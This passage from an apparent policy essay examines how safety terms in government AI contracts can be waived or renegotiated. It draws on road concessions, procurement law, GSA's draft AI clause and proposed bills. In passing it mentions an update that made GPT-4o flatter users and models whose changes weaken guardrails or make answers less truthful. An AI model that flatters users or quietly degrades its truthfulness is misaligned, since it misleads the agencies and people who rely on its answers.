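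All of these figures measure money. If the ministry had let an operator skip its inspections and no money had changed hands, the Chilean figures wouldn't show it.

### Bans on early changes

Peru's law bars most amendments to a concession in its first three years, and Colombia has a similar rule for additions and extensions. This makes it less attractive to bid low and renegotiate later, because the bidder must first accept three years of unfavorable terms. The ban also applies to a minister who wants to add works before an election.

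*Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations* shows why three years seemed a sensible length for a ban on renegotiation. It covers 61 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru between 1993 and 2010. The parties had changed 50 of them, and the first change always came within three years. This is evidence that a ban would affect many contracts, but it doesn't show whether the ban would work.

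A ban on early contract changes needs exceptions because genuine surprises also come early, but people can exploit those exceptions too. Peru, for example, allows early changes that lenders require. In February 2017 the government signed an amendment to the Chinchero airport concession less than three years after the original contract, and the transport minister resigned over it that May.

For AI, a three-year ban would outlast most federal deals. It would also prevent an agency from tightening a safety test that had become too easy. A ban only on weakening safety terms would avoid that problem, though someone would have to judge which changes count as weakening.

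### What procurement law does and doesn't limit

The EU, the UK and the United States all limit changes to signed public contracts, mainly out of fairness to the losing bidders, who might have won if the terms had been looser from the start.

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Public procurement directive of 2014 | Procurement Act 2023 | Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 |
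| Changes that usually need a new competition | Those that could have attracted other bidders, shift the economic balance toward the supplier or considerably widen the scope | Those that materially change the scope, shift the economic balance toward the supplier or alter the length by more than 10% | Those that bidders couldn't reasonably have expected |
| Exceptions | Changes the contract clearly provides for, small changes, unforeseeable events and some additional work | Similar | No fixed list or percentage |
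| What the public sees | A notice for some changes | A notice before many changes, and the text for larger contracts | Dates and amounts, but usually not the clauses |

Suppose an agency drops a requirement for independent testing, which saves the supplier a lot of money. In the EU or the UK, a rival could argue that this shifts the economic balance toward the supplier. In the US, the rival would have a harder case because the agency is still buying the same model for the same purpose. A separate US rule bars officials from giving up a contractual right for nothing, but a small price cut could satisfy that rule.

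EU and UK law make an exception that lets an agency buy additional work from its existing supplier without competition, up to 50% of the contract's original value, when changing supplier would cause technical problems and substantial duplicate costs. Dependence on a supplier therefore gives the agency a legal reason to buy more from it without competition.

These laws also rely heavily on rivals to complain. A rival may never learn about a waiver, or may want the same waiver itself. If the government itself wants weaker terms, a new competition only helps it find a supplier who will accept them, and the Pentagon easily found such suppliers in May.

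Many AI agreements escape these limits anyway:

- The Pentagon's prototype agreements fall outside the main federal purchasing rules.
- Testing agreements and memoranda usually involve no purchase, so there is nothing to put out to tender.
- A one-year deal can expire, and the new one can have different terms.
- A developer can change its usage policy or the model itself without touching the signed contract.

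### The General Services Administration's draft clause

GSA has drafted a clause that would put several of the missing protections into civilian contracts. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is best known for requiring contractors to allow "any lawful" use. It also let an agency and its contractor agree, for a single order, to revise the terms on refusals, privacy, portability and notice of model changes, but not those on incident reports, human oversight or the government's right to run its own tests.

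It is a good idea to have some terms that no single agency can waive, because a supplier then can't press agencies one at a time. But an agency that depended on its supplier could still have waived notice of model changes, which protects it against changes it can't see. On the other hand, the paragraph allowing that waiver would also have let an agency accept a developer's restrictions even though GSA's standard wording overrode them.

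GSA published a revised draft in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the draft would limit the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. The clause would also override any conflicting terms in the contractor's policies, so a developer couldn't weaken an agency's protections by rewriting its usage policy. But it would override a developer's safety restrictions too if they conflicted with the clause.

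| Event | Duty under the June draft |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans to replace the model or reduce data protection | Give 30 days' written notice |
| The contractor finds that a change has weakened safety guardrails or made answers less truthful | Give notice within 7 days |
| A security incident affects government data | Give notice within 72 hours, then daily updates |
| The agency wants to move its data elsewhere | Provide it in a standard format, with tools for the move |

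The government could also run automated tests on the model and suspend its use until the contractor fixed any problems, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026).

The draft would improve on the OneGov announcements, but it has gaps. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and began withdrawing it three days later, so notice within seven days could have come too late to help. The draft uses the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which would cover stolen data but might not cover a model's mistaken recommendations that caseworkers reject claims. A contractor that didn't fix a breach of the "unbiased AI principles", such as partisan answers, would have to pay decommissioning costs, but the draft has no comparable penalty for failing to report weaker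 guardrails.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) point out that most contractors build on somebody else's model. These contractors may learn about a change only when the developer publishes release notes, so they can't promise 30 days' notice. The coalition wants the clause to require only reasonable efforts, based on what contractors can find out.

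That objection is fair for a reseller but weak for a developer that sells its own model, because the developer knows when it plans to replace that model. If GSA accepted the change for everyone, the duty would stay in the contract but be much weaker. The coalition also suggests that GSA negotiate terms directly with the frontier developers and publish a list of accepted companies. This seems better because it puts the duty on the company that can carry it out.

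Nvidia objected on behalf of open-weight developers, who may never see government data or have a contract with the government. If they can't accept the clause's duties, agencies could lose access to the models that best protect them from a cut-off. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments and that some companies warned they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. Such warnings are a way of bargaining over a safety condition before anyone has signed it.

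The AI purchasing language due to take effect in October included some of the changes companies asked for, so the duties may now be looser than they were in June. How long they last depends partly on how GSA adopts them. GSA has said it might use a "deviation", a departure from its standing rules that a later administrator could reverse fairly easily. Formal rulemaking takes longer but is harder to undo.

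### How five safeguards compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases so far, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Who could still waive it | Main cost | Against firm-led changes | Against government-led changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in a statute | Congress, or officials who don't enforce it | Years of work to pass and update | Strong | Strong only if it binds the agency too |
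| Several suppliers and practice at switching | The agency, by skipping the practice | Staff time and a second system | Strong | None, and it may make them easier |
| Notice and retesting when a model changes | The official who accepts a model untested | Testers and slower upgrades | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Outside approval of waivers | Whoever can replace the body or declare an emergency | Delay, and experts with security clearance | Fairly strong | Fairly strong if the agency doesn't control the body |
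| Published amendments | Officials who classify them | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

### Putting the duty in a statute

Putting safety and transparency duties in a statute removes them from contract negotiations. If the law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, a benefits office has no power to waive that requirement in return for a discount.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

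| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
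| Most unusual feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would best protect safety conditions against developers. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an injured person could sue even if a regulator was lenient. But the proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

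None of the three would have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because they regulate what developers release, while Anthropic's limits concerned what the military does with a model. To protect those limits, Congress would have to bind the Pentagon, for example by prohibiting it from using AI to combine Americans' records without a warrant. The Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons is a directive, which its leaders can rewrite.

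A licensing system could even help a government that wants weaker terms. Suppose the commerce secretary has to approve a developer's new model in the same month that the Pentagon is asking the developer to drop a restriction. The developer could worry that refusing would jeopardize the approval, even if nobody mentions it. Clear published criteria and quick appeals to a court would reduce this risk but not remove it.

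Officials can also weaken a statute without amending it, by leaving the regulator with too little money or staff to enforce it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July version of that bill named a new under secretary to run the system but had no section setting up the office. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about another framework, whose pre-release check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test each new model.

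Companies bargain over statutes too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Still, lobbying Congress is more open than negotiating a private contract, and in this case the draft leaked and safety advocates widely criticised it.

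### Practising the switch

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, directs civilian agencies to avoid lock-in by looking for data portability and interoperability when they buy AI. This helps, but moving data isn't enough. The Pentagon spent most of its seven months on security approvals, rebuilding workflows and retraining. GSA's June draft would go somewhat further by requiring migration tools that also cover custom work done for the agency.

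An agency would learn more by actually switching suppliers. For one week a year, it could run a real task on a second supplier's model and record what broke.

In the earlier example of a dependent agency, a switching cost of 30 let the supplier raise the price from 10 to 20 a year. If regular practice cut that cost to 6, the supplier could charge at most 12 a year. A conscientious official with a fixed price could also refuse to waive the tests, because the agency would lose 18 over three years without them and only 6 by switching. The practice would be good value even if it cost 1 a year.

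The agency could easily waive this safeguard. Busy managers tend to cancel things like practice weeks, and nobody notices until the supplier makes a demand. The safeguard also offers no protection against a government that wants fewer restrictions. If the Pentagon had practised replacing Claude in 2025, it could have dropped Anthropic's limits sooner.

### Retesting a changed model

Notice of a change protects an agency only if somebody tests the new version. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep the old model available alongside its successor. Agencies would have had 30 days to compare the two for a major version change and 15 days for a minor one.

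For example, a benefits office could keep 500 old cases with known correct answers and run them through the current and new models. If the new model agreed with caseworkers' mistakes more often, the office would find out before anyone lost a payment. Testing would mostly take staff time, and it would delay improvements. Urgent security fixes shouldn't have to wait 30 days, so the agency could install them immediately and test them afterwards.

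The official who needs the new model can still approve it after poor test results, or skip the test. Retesting is therefore much better at catching a developer's unannounced change than at stopping a change the agency wants. If the Pentagon orders a model with "minimal refusal rates", a test that shows fewer refusals will look like a success.

### Outside approval and publication

Under a companion memorandum, M-25-21, civilian agencies must take precautions such as testing before they use AI for high-impact decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution that would seriously impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to the White House budget office, which creates a record. But an agency that can't work without a model can cite that dependence as the reason for the waiver, and the officer who decides works for the agency.

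An outside panel like Chile's would be harder to pressure. The agency would have to justify dropping a test to people who have no deadline to meet. The panel could hear secret evidence in private and publish only its conclusion. It would need experts who understand both AI and the agency's work and don't hope for a job at a developer, and there may not be many of them.

How well a panel can resist a change sought by the government depends mainly on who can dismiss it. A panel that reports to the defence secretary wouldn't have stopped Hegseth, but one that reports to Congress might at least have forced the Pentagon to make its case before it issued an ultimatum. In an emergency, the agency could waive a term immediately, but the waiver would lapse after two weeks unless the panel approved it.

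Publishing amendments is cheaper and doesn't need a new institution. Engel and colleagues recommend posting every contract change and its cost online, so that people can question the reasons for the change. They don't separate the effect of publication from the effects of the rest of Chile's reform. The only evidence from AI is one suggestive case, the surveillance amendment that OpenAI and the Pentagon made after the public backlash.

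Publishing amendments doesn't stop either side from making a bad change, and officials can avoid publication by classifying the text. It would help if they had to publish at least the date of each amendment, who asked for it and whether it weakened a safety condition.

### When the model changes every few months

The strongest practical objection to firm rules is that they go out of date. Andrew Freedman leads Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers for AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." For example, a contract from early 2025 might require tests of what a chatbot says, while the agency now uses an agent that sends emails and changes records. If nobody can update the tests, the developer will keep passing them and the agency will learn nothing about what the agent does.

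But some duties stay useful much longer than others. A list of 200 test questions may be useless within a year, whereas a duty to report serious incidents or publish amendments should still make sense in ten years.

Engel and colleagues address a similar problem in road contracts by recommending that firms bid for a total amount of toll revenue instead of a fixed number of years. Suppose a firm bids $500 million, ignoring interest. If drivers pay $50 million a year, the concession ends after ten years. If traffic is half as heavy, it ends after twenty. Nobody has to renegotiate, because the contract already provides for the change in traffic.

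An AI contract could likewise require each new version to pass the evaluator's current tests, without listing them. The developer couldn't insist on last year's easier test, and the agency could use a harder one without reopening the contract. This would give whoever writes the tests a lot of power, and a government that wanted fewer refusals could remove the tests that measured them. The contract would therefore need a minimum standard that the evaluator could raise on its own but lower only with outside approval.
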